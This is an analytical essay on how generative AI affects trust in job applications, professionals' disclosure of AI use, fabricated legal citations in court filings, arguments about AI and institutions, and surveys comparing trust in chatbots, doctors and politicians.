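Galdin and Silbert's forecast is gloomier. They modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then simulated what would happen if writing took no effort and employers therefore learned nothing from letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often, and average wages fell by 5 per cent. Without informative letters, employers gave more weight to price, and abler workers found it harder to underbid others because they tended to have higher costs.

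The two results conflict less than they seem to. Cui and colleagues tracked totals, while the simulation's main result concerns which workers get the jobs. A market can fill the same number of jobs at the same pay with less able people. The simulated fall in hiring, from 40.9 to 40.2 per cent of posted jobs, would also be easy to miss in real data. The steady completion rate is some evidence against a large drop in quality, but an employer can accept a finished website and still be disappointed with it.

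The rollout was also a much smaller shock than the simulated one. Workers used the tool for about 17 per cent of all applications, and tailoring still predicted callbacks roughly half as strongly as before. The simulation removed the whole signal and let everyone adjust fully, whereas the rollout data stop five months after the launch.

The model's definition of ability is another reason for caution. Galdin and Silbert could not test workers' programming, so they inferred ability from their bids and the effort they put into applying. An excellent programmer who hates writing letters might therefore count as less able. They also estimate that observable characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. Yet in the same data, workers with better reputations more often finished jobs with five stars. If reputation is a better guide to ability than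 they estimate, losing the letters would do less damage than the simulation suggests.

Galdin and Silbert's figures for the period after ChatGPT loosely fit the simulation. The average winning bid was about 5 per cent lower than before, and the hiring rate was about 3 per cent lower. But applications per job had more than doubled, from 29 to 63, and AI had changed coding itself, so weaker signals may not be the cause.

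### Cover letters in experiments

Unlike most freelancers, graduates looking for a first job often have almost no work history. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues recruited 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities in spring 2024 to write an application to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. The researchers gave a random group access to ChatGPT 3.5 and a short guide to using it, and blocked it for the rest. Two recruiters from the chosen company then graded each application without knowing about the two groups.

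ChatGPT raised the letters' grades by about 0.22 standard deviations, with the largest gains among the weakest letters. It cut language errors by more than a third but made the letters harder to read because it used longer words. It had no detectable effect on the chance of an interview, though with only 137 students the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. The improvement came mainly in the opening and closing paragraphs, while recruiters cared most about clarity and why the applicant wanted the job. Current models write far better than ChatGPT 3.5, so they may no longer be weak at explaining an applicant's motivation.

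The researchers then asked 401 recruiters, hired online, to grade a sample of the letters. Recruiters who tried to identify the letters written with ChatGPT were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The researchers told other recruiters exactly which letters had AI help. These recruiters did not mark those letters down, but they rated strong letters written without AI more highly than did recruiters who knew only that some letters had AI help.

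Suspicion may explain part of that difference. Recruiters who knew only that some letters involved ChatGPT seemed less inclined to interview the writers of strong unaided letters than recruiters who knew nothing. This evidence is weak because it rests on two letters, but it is consistent with the discount that employers on Freelancer.com applied to everyone. In a survey by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, 89 per cent of employers in the UK and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated (Kitson, 2026, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*).

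The European Union is discussing one remedy, requiring applicants to disclose AI help, according to SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*. But if recruiters can't detect AI, they can't check the disclosures either. The experimenter in Erlei's market guaranteed that disclosures were true, and no one does that for real job applications.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI can make applications more or less informative, depending on whether experts or novices gain more from using it. Suppose an expert's pitch would score 70 without AI and a novice's 50. If AI adds 5 points to the expert's pitch and 20 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, and random variation between pitches can easily hide it. If AI adds 15 points to the expert's pitch and 5 to the novice's, the gap grows to 30, and evaluators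 can tell the two apart more easily than before.

Researchers had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then compared evaluators' guesses about each person's expertise with the known facts. Access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 per cent overall. Among people from non-English-speaking countries, however, it helped experts more than novices and evaluators became more accurate, probably because poor English had been hiding some people's expertise.

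### Do degrees and licences gain value?

None of these studies measured how much weight employers give to degrees, licences or referrals, so applying their findings to these credentials is partly inference. By Spence's logic, a signal should keep its value as long as it remains harder for weak applicants to obtain than for strong ones. A chatbot can write a nurse's cover letter, but it can't easily take a supervised licensing exam or complete a clinical placement for her. A former manager who recommends her by telephone risks their own credibility, like one of Coleman's advisers.

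Employers seem to want evidence that is harder to fake. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiments, evaluators' demand for costlier checks, such as background investigations, rose by about 6 to 9 per cent when candidates could use ChatGPT. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) describes another Greenhouse survey, of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, in which more than half of employers had added an extra human interview. Greenhouse has a commercial interest in the problem, and the survey doesn't show whether the extra interviews led to better hiring. Employers also carry out these interviews themselves, and such checks could replace a degree as easily as support it.

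The case against degrees is that students now use AI to produce much of the work behind them. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) cites a field experiment at a UK university in which examiners missed 94 per cent of AI-written exam answers. Those answers scored half a grade boundary above real students' work. The result mainly concerns unsupervised exams, since few students could copy from a chatbot under supervision. The paper also cites a large survey of US undergraduates, which estimates that about one in ten AI users have submitted AI-generated content knowing it might break the rules. The estimate may be low, since some students probably won't admit this, and permitted AI help can also make marks less informative.

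AI may reduce how much students learn as well as how well a degree distinguishes between them. Essays and problem sets build skill while they measure it, so a student who hands them to a chatbot may graduate knowing less. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model of education, submitted work has no market value of its own. As long as employers can still tell students apart by that work, access to AI makes some students worse off and none better off.

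Supervision doesn't solve the whole problem. In *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026), engineering students in India described using AI to predict exam questions and rehearse the answers, so even a pass earned without cheating could reflect less understanding. Some also said that students cheated with AI in employers' screening tests and that interviews had become tougher. One called the interviews "a lot harder than what the actual job might be". These are students' impressions, and the study did not compare interviews before and after AI.

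Both sides may be right, because a credential can become less informative and still be the best evidence an employer has. In the invented pool of 100 applicants, suppose that 70 per cent of strong applicants and 30 per cent of weak ones have a good degree. An applicant with a good degree then has a 37 per cent chance of being strong, compared with 50 per cent for one with a tailored letter. If AI-assisted coursework raises the shares with good degrees to 80 and 50 per cent, the chance for an applicant with a good degree falls to 29 per cent. But the chance for one with a tailored letter is now only 21 per cent, so an employer who used to read the letters first would now do better to start with the degrees. If employers begin to rely more on degrees, that won't by itself show that they trust universities more.

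Licences that depend on supervised exams and practice are probably stronger hiring signals than degrees. A board can also withdraw a licence after misconduct, which a university rarely does with a degree. But most jobs don't require a licence. Universities could give more weight to supervised exams, although exams miss some of what a long project measures, such as whether a student can plan months of work.

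### Who loses when track records matter more

Before ChatGPT, 71 per cent of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's data had never won a job on the platform. For them, a careful letter was one of the few ways to compete with someone who had 200 good reviews. If employers stop believing letters, these workers may not get the first job that would earn them a review. Cui and colleagues warn that the shift to reputation could favour established workers. They also expect less informative letters to do more harm among first-time job seekers and university applicants, who may have little other evidence to offer.

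In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, workers as a group lost about 4 per cent of their gains from the market, while employers came out slightly ahead because lower wages more than made up for less able hires. Able workers with high costs fared worst, and employers hired them 24 per cent less often. An experienced developer in an expensive city, for example, might be unable to match a low bid and no longer able to show in a cover letter why she is worth more.

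Returning to referrals would hurt people with few connections. It would also bring back some of the personal trust that Zucker thought formal institutions had partly replaced. Money may matter more too. Some of the Indian students said that free AI tools were not good enough for interview preparation and that few of their classmates could pay for better ones.

Some newcomers gain from AI, at least at first. Cowgill and colleagues' results suggest that a skilled programmer who writes poor English can now explain what she knows. But she benefits only if employers still read what she sends, and they may have less time to do so where applications are unlimited. Freelancer.com caps the number of bids a worker can make each month, so each bid leaves fewer for other jobs. Cui and colleagues think this may be why the tool did not cause a flood of applications there. By contrast, they note that LinkedIn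 reported a 45 per cent rise in applications in one year.

Applicants also seem to be losing trust in hiring. In a 2025 Greenhouse survey that Warnock (2026) cites in *AI didn’t fix hiring. It built a bigger black hole*, 62 per cent of American entry-level workers from Generation Z said their trust in hiring had fallen over the past year. Employers' own use of AI may explain this better than AI-written letters, because more than half of the American job seekers surveyed had had an AI-led interview.

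Galdin suggests in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers could try someone on the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. This would let newcomers without a reputation prove themselves. On a $100 job, a trial would put about $10 at risk, but an employer with 60 applicants would still have to decide whom to try.

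## 2023 to 2026: trust in professionals and institutions that use AI

Employers on Freelancer.com discounted cover letters once they suspected that software had written them. Professionals who use AI may meet similar suspicion. Patients may trust a dermatologist less if she runs a photograph of a mole through an AI system, even though she still has her licence and malpractice insurance and still answers to a board for the diagnosis. The loss of trust could be limited to her, or it could extend to other dermatologists and the medical profession.

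### Admitting to AI use

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people trust someone less for disclosing that they used AI in their work. More than 5,000 people judged professors, analysts, supervisors, designers and investment funds, among others. Participants consistently put less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not.

According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell by 16 per cent when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, 18 per cent when a firm disclosed it in its advertising and 20 per cent when graphic designers disclosed it. These percentages are falls in a questionnaire score, not the share of people who stopped trusting. For example, a drop from 5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale is 16 per cent.

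Glessmer (2025), in notes on the paper, reports that students had less trust in a teacher who graded with AI than in one who used a teaching assistant, so delegation alone doesn't explain the penalty. A general suspicion of algorithms doesn't explain it either, because people trusted an AI system that did a task by itself more than a person who used AI for the same task. This suggests that putting a doctor in charge of the software may not keep patients' trust.

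Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty as a loss of legitimacy, meaning the perception that someone's conduct is proper for their role. People expect a professional to do the thinking herself, and disclosing AI use draws attention to the part she didn't do. For *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had begun using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was appropriate, and the rest, about four in ten, had none. Those with concerns called the practice unusual or insincere, or thought the acquaintance was "taking the easy route." The researchers had prompted them to consider each of these themes in turn, so they might not have raised all three unasked.

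In the experiment that followed, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half of them also learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. That group's trust in him averaged 2.38, compared with 2.81 among those who saw no mention of AI. The gap is 0.46 standard deviations, which would put the typical score after disclosure at about the 32nd percentile of scores without it. The estimate is rough because there were so few participants, and the figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap of about 0.04 to 0.8 points. A second experiment found the same pattern.

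Most people would want a human to put some effort into a dismissal letter, so the penalty may be smaller for a spreadsheet. The participants also knew nothing else about the director. A patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years has plenty of other evidence, and Schilke and Reimann leave open whether their results apply to established relationships.

The experiments don't show whether the loss of trust was a mistake. Students should trust a professor less if grading with AI makes him read essays less carefully, and more if the AI catches errors he would have missed. Participants usually had no way to know which was true, and they judged the disclosure by what it suggested about the professor's effort.

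### Being found out

Professionals could avoid this loss of trust by not disclosing their AI use, but Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed it than when people disclosed it themselves. They conclude in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that disclosure may therefore be the better policy.

Whether a professor keeps more trust by disclosing that he uses AI depends on how likely he is to be found out. Suppose disclosure lowers students' trust in him by 16 points and exposure would lower it by 30, an invented figure. If he thinks the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, he loses an average of 6 points by staying silent. Disclosure becomes the better choice only when the chance of exposure is above 16/30, or 53 per cent. A professor who cares only about his reputation will therefore often stay silent,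 and his students will trust him more than a colleague who uses AI in the same way and discloses it.

Making disclosure compulsory doesn't remove the trust penalty, which appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It also puts people who obey the rule at a disadvantage unless someone catches those who don't. Schilke and Reimann suggest that AI detectors could enforce the rule, but Glessmer calls such detectors questionable. A hospital could instead record which systems its doctors used on which patients. Those records would be harder to evade than a detector that analyzes the finished text.

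The penalty may fade as AI use becomes ordinary. People with a favourable view of technology imposed a smaller one, and Schilke and Reimann expect disclosure to cause less alarm where AI use is typical. But people who used AI themselves were no more forgiving. EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work*, written by the same researchers, reports that people fault others for using AI while using it themselves, and that describing it as just a tool doesn't help. Perhaps norms for a role change more slowly than habits, so someone who drafts her own emails with a chatbot may still expect her lawyer to write his own letters.

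### Doctors who use AI

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), which Glessmer quotes, Shekar and colleagues compared how people reacted to medical answers from doctors and from AI. Participants rated the AI's answers, particularly the accurate ones, as equal to or better than the doctors' answers on every measure. But they trusted an answer more if they believed a doctor had written it. Labelling an answer as the work of a doctor assisted by AI did not significantly improve their evaluations.

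The preference for the doctor's label looks like institution-based trust, since participants learned from it only that the writer had a doctor's training. They should have expected both that training and the software's thoroughness from the label for a doctor assisted by AI, but that label brought no gain. This result is milder than the one for professors and designers, since a label can fail to help without doing harm. A licence may protect a doctor from some of the suspicion that falls on a designer, but showing this would require an experiment that varies the licence and the AI use separately.

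The answers in these experiments were also written. In person, at what Giddens called an access point, such as a consulting room, a dermatologist can show the effort and judgement that people fear AI has replaced by explaining what the software flagged and why she disagrees with it. Experiments with labelled text leave out this meeting, so they may overstate how much trust a good doctor would lose by using AI, or understate how much a doctor would lose by staring at a screen.

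Shekar and colleagues' participants rated answers, and a low rating for one answer need not lower anyone's confidence in medicine. But *Institutional Trust in Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 philosophical chapter, argues that AI makes trust in medicine more like trust in science, where people depend on an institution and seldom on a particular person. On this account, patients become less likely to get angry at individual doctors after a mistake but more likely to blame the institution, and their trust in it may erode over time.

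Such blame could be reasonable. A tired dermatologist's missed melanoma reveals little about other dermatologists, but if an AI system used by 500 clinics misses one, patients at all 500 have reason to worry about their own care. The chapter doesn't measure whether patients reason this way.

### Invented citations in court

In June 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists *Mata* in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his database of court decisions about material that AI fabricated.

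Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in the database at the end of December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had recorded 76 confirmed or suspected cases by 3 September 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 by 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

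These figures include only fabrications that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. They rise when more people use AI, and also when judges and opponents start checking. Nobody can turn them into an error rate without knowing how many filings were prepared with AI. Hicks adds that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. They have no law licence to lose and may never have learned how to look up a case, so the total is a poor measure of lawyers' reliability.

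Judges have mostly treated the person who signed a filing as responsible for it. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute. The judge had found "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings in three of the lawyer's filings, and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a rule change in one court system that requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

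A court could previously save time by assuming that a cited case was real, since a lawyer had little to gain from inventing one that an opponent could look up. Now someone has to check every citation, because a clerk who looks up only 5 of the 30 in a brief has a one-in-six chance of finding a single fake. Judges told Bloomberg Government that fake citations distract from the merits of cases. If trust means relaxing one's checks, as Perret and colleagues propose, then judges who now look up every citation trust lawyers less than they did, although this loss of trust is between members of the same institution.

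Lawyers still need to check the output of specialist software. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article which found that legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Newer tools may do better, but that could also encourage lawyers to check less. AI use in the profession is already routine. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

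An invented case is also one of the easiest mistakes to catch, because anyone with access to court records can search for it. Hicks warns of AI-written arguments that "quietly hurt the client". A client whose lawyer cites only genuine cases but overlooks her best defence will probably never find out about the mistake. For her, legal advice is a credence good, like the treatments in Erlei's market, and sanctions for fake citations give her little protection.

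Neither Charlotin nor Lee measures what the public thinks of lawyers or courts. Confidence could fall as people read about fabricated cases, but readers who learn that a judge caught the lawyer and made him pay might be reassured. An experiment could test for both reactions by showing some people a report of an invented citation and others the same report with the judge's response, then asking both groups how much they trust the lawyer, the legal profession and the courts.

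### News from newsrooms and chatbots

Readers can rarely check a news story against the events, so they depend on the newsroom's procedures. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments from 2022 on how people judge the accuracy of AI-written news. The researchers found that disclosing AI authorship hurt trust.

Newer work suggests that the wording of a disclosure matters. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) varied how much detail readers received about a newsroom's use of AI and found that not every disclosure lowered trust. A newspaper may therefore be able to tell readers about its use of AI and lose less trust, though a disclosure that says too little to cause concern may also say too little to help readers judge the story.

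A newspaper can choose whether to use AI in its own newsroom, but not whether readers ask a chatbot for the news. If the chatbot attributes a false figure to the paper, a reader might blame the company that runs the chatbot, or might remember only that the paper got it wrong. In the second case, the paper would lose trust through a mistake that its editors didn't make and probably never saw. Printing a correction, its usual way of repairing trust, would reach few of the people who had read the error. Disclosure experiments can't settle whom readers blame here, because in those experiments the newsroom is responsible for the AI.

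### Hartzog and Silbey's argument

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the Boston University law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that the damage from AI goes far beyond individual mistakes. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean the rule of law, universities, the press and democracy. They claim that AI weakens institutions when people use it as its designers intended, even where an organisation deploys it well.

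Hartzog and Silbey argue that an institution survives only while people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence. They say people sustain this belief through everyday dealings with one another. Trained people apply the institution's rules, explain their decisions and answer for them, and over time they adapt the rules to new circumstances. According to Hartzog and Silbey, AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people from each other. They conclude that an institution that suffers all three harms becomes rigid, loses its legitimacy and cannot survive.

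On expertise, Hartzog and Silbey argue that an institution loses whether the AI is right or wrong. If it is right, staff practise less, employers value them less, and new employees no longer learn from the people they replace. If it is wrong, somebody has to find and correct the mistake. For example, judges and opposing parties have to deal with invented citations in court filings, even though they may not have used AI themselves.

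The evidence for lost skill is weaker. Hartzog and Silbey rely partly on a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI, but people can save effort on one task to put it into another. Their further claim that AI can only draw on the past and rarely produces original ideas has become less credible. The argument about skill doesn't depend on that claim, though, because a more capable system gives people even less reason to practise.

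The argument needs to compare the time AI saves with the time spent checking it. If a hospital's AI saves its dermatologists ten hours a week and checking its output takes two, they have eight hours left, some of which they could spend training juniors. Hartzog and Silbey expect financial pressure to lead hospitals to cut jobs instead. That is plausible and may well be true of many hospitals, but it makes the harm depend on what managers do with the time saved.

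Hartzog and Silbey worry that moral choices become hidden when software makes decisions. When an insurer's AI refuses to cover a treatment, the patient may learn only that her costs have gone up. They also imagine a taxpayer who is billed $100,000 in back taxes and told that a new AI system found the debt, although nobody knows how. The taxpayer can't tell whether the system would treat a similar person the same way, and has no reasoning to contest. They add that AI removes people who might refuse to go along with a decision. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a computer error.

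The citation cases partly answer this worry, because judges still found a responsible person and demanded an explanation when lawyers had used AI. But those lawyers were asking a human judge for a decision. The taxpayer's case is harder because the tax office itself uses the software and would be judging its own system unless a court stepped in. The sanctions against lawyers also don't show how well courts would supervise an AI system that judges themselves relied on.

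Hartzog and Silbey consider a proposed remedy in which a human remains accountable, staff can verify that the system works, and an organisation uses AI only where this doesn't damage its legitimacy. They argue that people under pressure to save time and money won't keep to these conditions. The case of the lawyers who filed material that ChatGPT had invented, without looking it up, supports their argument. A footnote credits the legal scholar Ari Waldman with a different view, that AI moves judgement from people who know a field such as health care to people who know how to code. If so, judgement would not have disappeared, but the patient would need a reason to trust the coders.

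On isolation, they argue that people who consult agreeable software instead of colleagues lose practice in handling disagreement, which institutions need in order to change. Their most concrete evidence is a survey about "workslop", meaning AI output so poor that it creates work for its recipients. Of those recipients, 54 per cent saw the sender as less creative, 50 per cent as less capable and 42 per cent as less trustworthy.

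This fits the disclosure experiments, but it's weak evidence of isolation. People also think less of colleagues who write bad reports without AI, and someone can distrust a colleague while talking to him every day. The survey would bear on the premise if it showed that heavy AI users consulted their colleagues less, or that teams got worse at settling disputes after adopting AI.

### Working badly and losing trust

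Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion requires the public to notice the damage and withdraw its support. The experiments suggest that trust and performance can change independently. In the warehouse experiment, both groups read the same letter from the director, and trust in him fell only because some readers learned that ChatGPT was involved. Conversely, dermatologists could gradually forget how to assess a mole without software while their patients remain satisfied, because the software is usually right and nobody tells the patients about the lost skill.

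Hartzog and Silbey's theory and Schilke and Reimann's both explain trust through legitimacy, but they make different predictions. Hartzog and Silbey expect institutions to lose more legitimacy as AI spreads. In Schilke and Reimann's theory, disclosing AI use alarms people partly because they don't regard it as normal, so the alarm should weaken as AI spreads. Repeating the 2025 experiments every year or two, with the same tasks, would help to decide between the theories.

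A shrinking penalty could mean that people had sensibly learned that AI-assisted work was good, or that they had stopped paying attention to who did the work, so it would not prove that institutions were healthy. If people had stopped paying attention, they would keep trusting institutions that no longer deserved it as much. That might be more dangerous than distrust, because distrustful patients at least ask for a second opinion.

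None of the evidence described here tracks public trust in courts, medicine or universities before and after they adopted AI. Schilke and Reimann measured trust in particular people and firms, and Charlotin counts court decisions. Hartzog and Silbey infer a loss of legitimacy from how they think institutions work, so their prediction of collapse is theoretical, although the harms they describe in courts and offices are real.

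### Perlman's question about the baseline

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026 by asking "relative to what?", a question Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* quotes from his abstract. He argues that they compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to be. They describe universities as pursuing free inquiry and courts as holding power to account. Actual universities and courts often fall short of this, and Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time".

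The choice of baseline matters most for people who can't afford a lawyer. According to Paul Horwitz's Jotwell review of both papers, Perlman points out that imperfect help from AI looks poor compared with a competent lawyer but may look good compared with no help at all. Suppose that 100 tenants have a good defence against eviction, but only 20 manage to file it without AI. With a chatbot's help, 60 file, but the court rejects 6 of those filings because they cite invented cases. In this example, 54 tenants get their defence heard instead of 20, but the court has three times as many filings to read, including the 6 with invented cases.

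Both sides could cite this example, because the tenants are much better off but the court's work has become harder and less pleasant. Trust in the court might rise among the tenants and fall among the judges. Perlman's question therefore means that any assessment must count the 34 extra tenants whom the court heard as well as the 6 fabrications, but it doesn't refute Hartzog and Silbey.

Horwitz thinks the disagreement is partly about how to act under uncertainty. Perlman wants to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each use of AI. Hartzog and Silbey can be read as taking a precautionary view, that the threat of a catastrophic and irreversible loss justifies strong measures before the evidence is complete. Their position is more persuasive for uses that are hard to undo. A court can drop a faulty citation checker in a week, but a hospital that has stopped training people to examine moles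 would need years to train new ones.

Horwitz also doubts that AI started the trouble, though he thinks AI is making it worse. He argues that people had been losing respect for institutional roles and hierarchies for years, and gives the example of *New York Times* reporters who in 2020 successfully pressed for a say over the separate opinion section.

Perlman, a law school dean, disclosed that he had come up with nearly all the points himself but that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been "exceptionally helpful in drafting the text". Horwitz jokingly responds by putting Perlman's name in quotation marks. He goes on to say that Perlman raises his question skilfully, but the joke still shows the disclosure penalty.

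### Reforming institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. They see institutions as an important source of stability while AI changes society, and reject both letting AI sweep them aside and protecting them as they are. They think the speed at which people and organisations change limits AI's effects more than the technology's capabilities do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they want to ask how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient. They also criticise bans on AI legal advice as defending existing arrangements for their own sake.

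Their essay announces a research organisation and sets out its views, so it is more a programme than evidence that reform works. The courts provide a partial test of whether it does. Within about three years of *Mata*, judges had developed sanctions, at least one court system had changed its rules, and Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, was offering free tools for checking AI's work against real court records. Hartzog and Silbey themselves give an older example. When commercial legal databases offered law schools cheap access in exchange for training students on the companies' products, universities helped build free public collections of legal information instead.

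These responses are evidence against the claim that AI leaves institutions unable to adapt, but they haven't stopped the problem. Charlotin's total roughly tripled in about the first nine months of 2026, though some of that growth may come from better detection. Rules aimed at lawyers also do little to help people who represent themselves. A court could reach these litigants by running every filing through a citation checker on arrival and returning any filing that cites a case the checker can't find, before a judge or an opponent spends time on it.

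Other reforms will be harder. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. It is possible to check a citation or whether a biopsy found cancer, but there is no checkable answer to whether a criminal sentence is fair or a treatment is worth its risks. An institution can't automate its supervision of those decisions in the same way, so it would have to keep paying people skilled enough to disagree with the software, even in years when they rarely do.

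## 2024 to 2026: what surveys say about trust in professions, institutions and chatbots

Pollsters have asked the general public directly how far they trust doctors, politicians and chatbots. Court sanctions and experiments with disclosure labels provide little evidence of this. Two of the pollsters' recent results seem to contradict each other.

The polling company Ipsos regularly asks people which professions they consider trustworthy, and in 2026 it added AI chatbots to the list. On average across 31 countries, 23 per cent of people considered chatbots trustworthy and 40 per cent considered them untrustworthy, while 58 per cent considered doctors trustworthy (Ipsos, 2026). Chatbots did much better in a 2025 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. According to its *How the World Lives with AI*, only family doctors and public research institutions scored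 higher than chatbots, while elected representatives, civil servants, corporations and religious leaders all scored lower.

The table shows the two surveys side by side. The project's percentages come from *Computer says yes* (Gunz, 2026), a fund manager's article that quotes them.

| Group | Ipsos: trustworthy | Collective Intelligence Project: trusted to act in people's best interests |
|---|---|---|
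| Doctors (the project asked about family doctors) | 58% | 87% |
| AI chatbots | 23% | 57% |
| Business leaders (the project asked about large corporations) | 24% | 36% |
| Politicians | 13% | 33% |

Both surveys put doctors well above chatbots and chatbots above politicians. They mainly disagree about how many people trust chatbots at all.

### Wording, sample and comparison group

Every group in the table scores higher in the project's results than in Ipsos's: doctors by 29 points, politicians by 20 and chatbots by 34. The project's question or participants therefore seem to raise trust ratings in general, and perhaps only a small part of the 34-point gap is specific to chatbots.

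Ipsos asked whether each group was trustworthy, and about 37 per cent of people did not rate chatbots as either trustworthy or untrustworthy. The project asked how much people trusted each group to act in their best interests. That is an easier test for a chatbot, which answers only the person typing, than for a politician, who has to weigh one voter's interests against everyone else's. The question also leaves out accuracy. A patient could believe that a chatbot is acting in her best interests and still expect it to get her diagnosis wrong.

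The samples differ too. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes with participants from Prolific, a company that finds people for paid studies. According to Prolific, the questions are available in seven languages. Each round has about 1,000 participants in roughly 70 countries, an average of about 15 per country. The sample leaves out anyone who is offline or speaks none of the seven languages, though the project calls it representative of the globe.

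People who take part in paid online studies probably use AI more than the general population. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in the sixth round, 53 per cent of participants aged 18 to 35 and 42 per cent of older participants used AI tools every day. By comparison, 1,919 of the 3,488 Americans (55 per cent) whom Pew Research Center surveyed in June 2026 used chatbots at all.

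The choice of participants can distort a survey's measure of trust in chatbots. Suppose that 60 per cent of chatbot users trust chatbots and 10 per cent of other people do. The survey will show 55 per cent trusting chatbots if nine in ten participants are users, but 35 per cent if only half are. International surveys often have this problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI data, warns that a large online survey of 47 countries may overrepresent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies.

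The comparison group affects how the result sounds. A newspaper could accurately report from Ipsos's figures that people are nearly twice as likely to trust a chatbot as a politician, or from the project's figures that trust in family doctors is 30 points higher than trust in chatbots. Trust in politicians is low in both surveys, so exceeding it provides little evidence that a chatbot could replace a professional whom most people trust.

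### What the project's 58 per cent means

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports the project's best-known finding, that "58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives". Read literally, this means that 58 in 100 people rated chatbots higher. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) repeats the claim in that form.

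Other accounts use the same number differently. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58 per cent of participants in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives the same figures.

In *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project explains that it asked people how much they trusted or distrusted particular groups to act in their best interests, and then compared the percentages. This fits the second version, so 58 per cent is most likely the share of people who trust chatbots, and nobody had to choose between a chatbot and a politician.

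The two readings can give very different figures. If people either trust a group or don't, at least 30 per cent (58 − 28) must trust chatbots but not elected officials. That share reaches 58 per cent only if nobody trusts both. People can also trust or distrust to different degrees, so someone who distrusts both may still distrust elected officials more. The project has released its dataset, and counting the participants who rated chatbots higher would give the actual share.

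The share of people who trust chatbots varies between the Collective Intelligence Project's publications. *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives 50 per cent, and the project's annual report also gives 55 per cent. Each round surveys about 1,000 people, so chance alone would normally move a result by about 3 points. The gap between 50 and 58 per cent probably has another cause, such as combining different rounds or counting mild trust differently.

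One question asked participants to compare AI directly with their government representatives, and about 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf. The figure has been stable, at 38 per cent in the sixth round and 36.6 per cent in the ninth, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. That is a striking share, though well short of a majority, and people who think AI could decide better do not necessarily want it to decide.

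### What Americans want from AI in medicine

Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, asked 3,488 US adults about eight tasks. Asking about specific tasks can show which parts of a doctor's work people would give to a chatbot, which a general question about chatbots doesn't. The participants belong to Pew's standing panel, whose members Pew selects at random (Pasquini 2026, *Methodology*), so the results are a better guide to US public opinion than a survey of volunteers.

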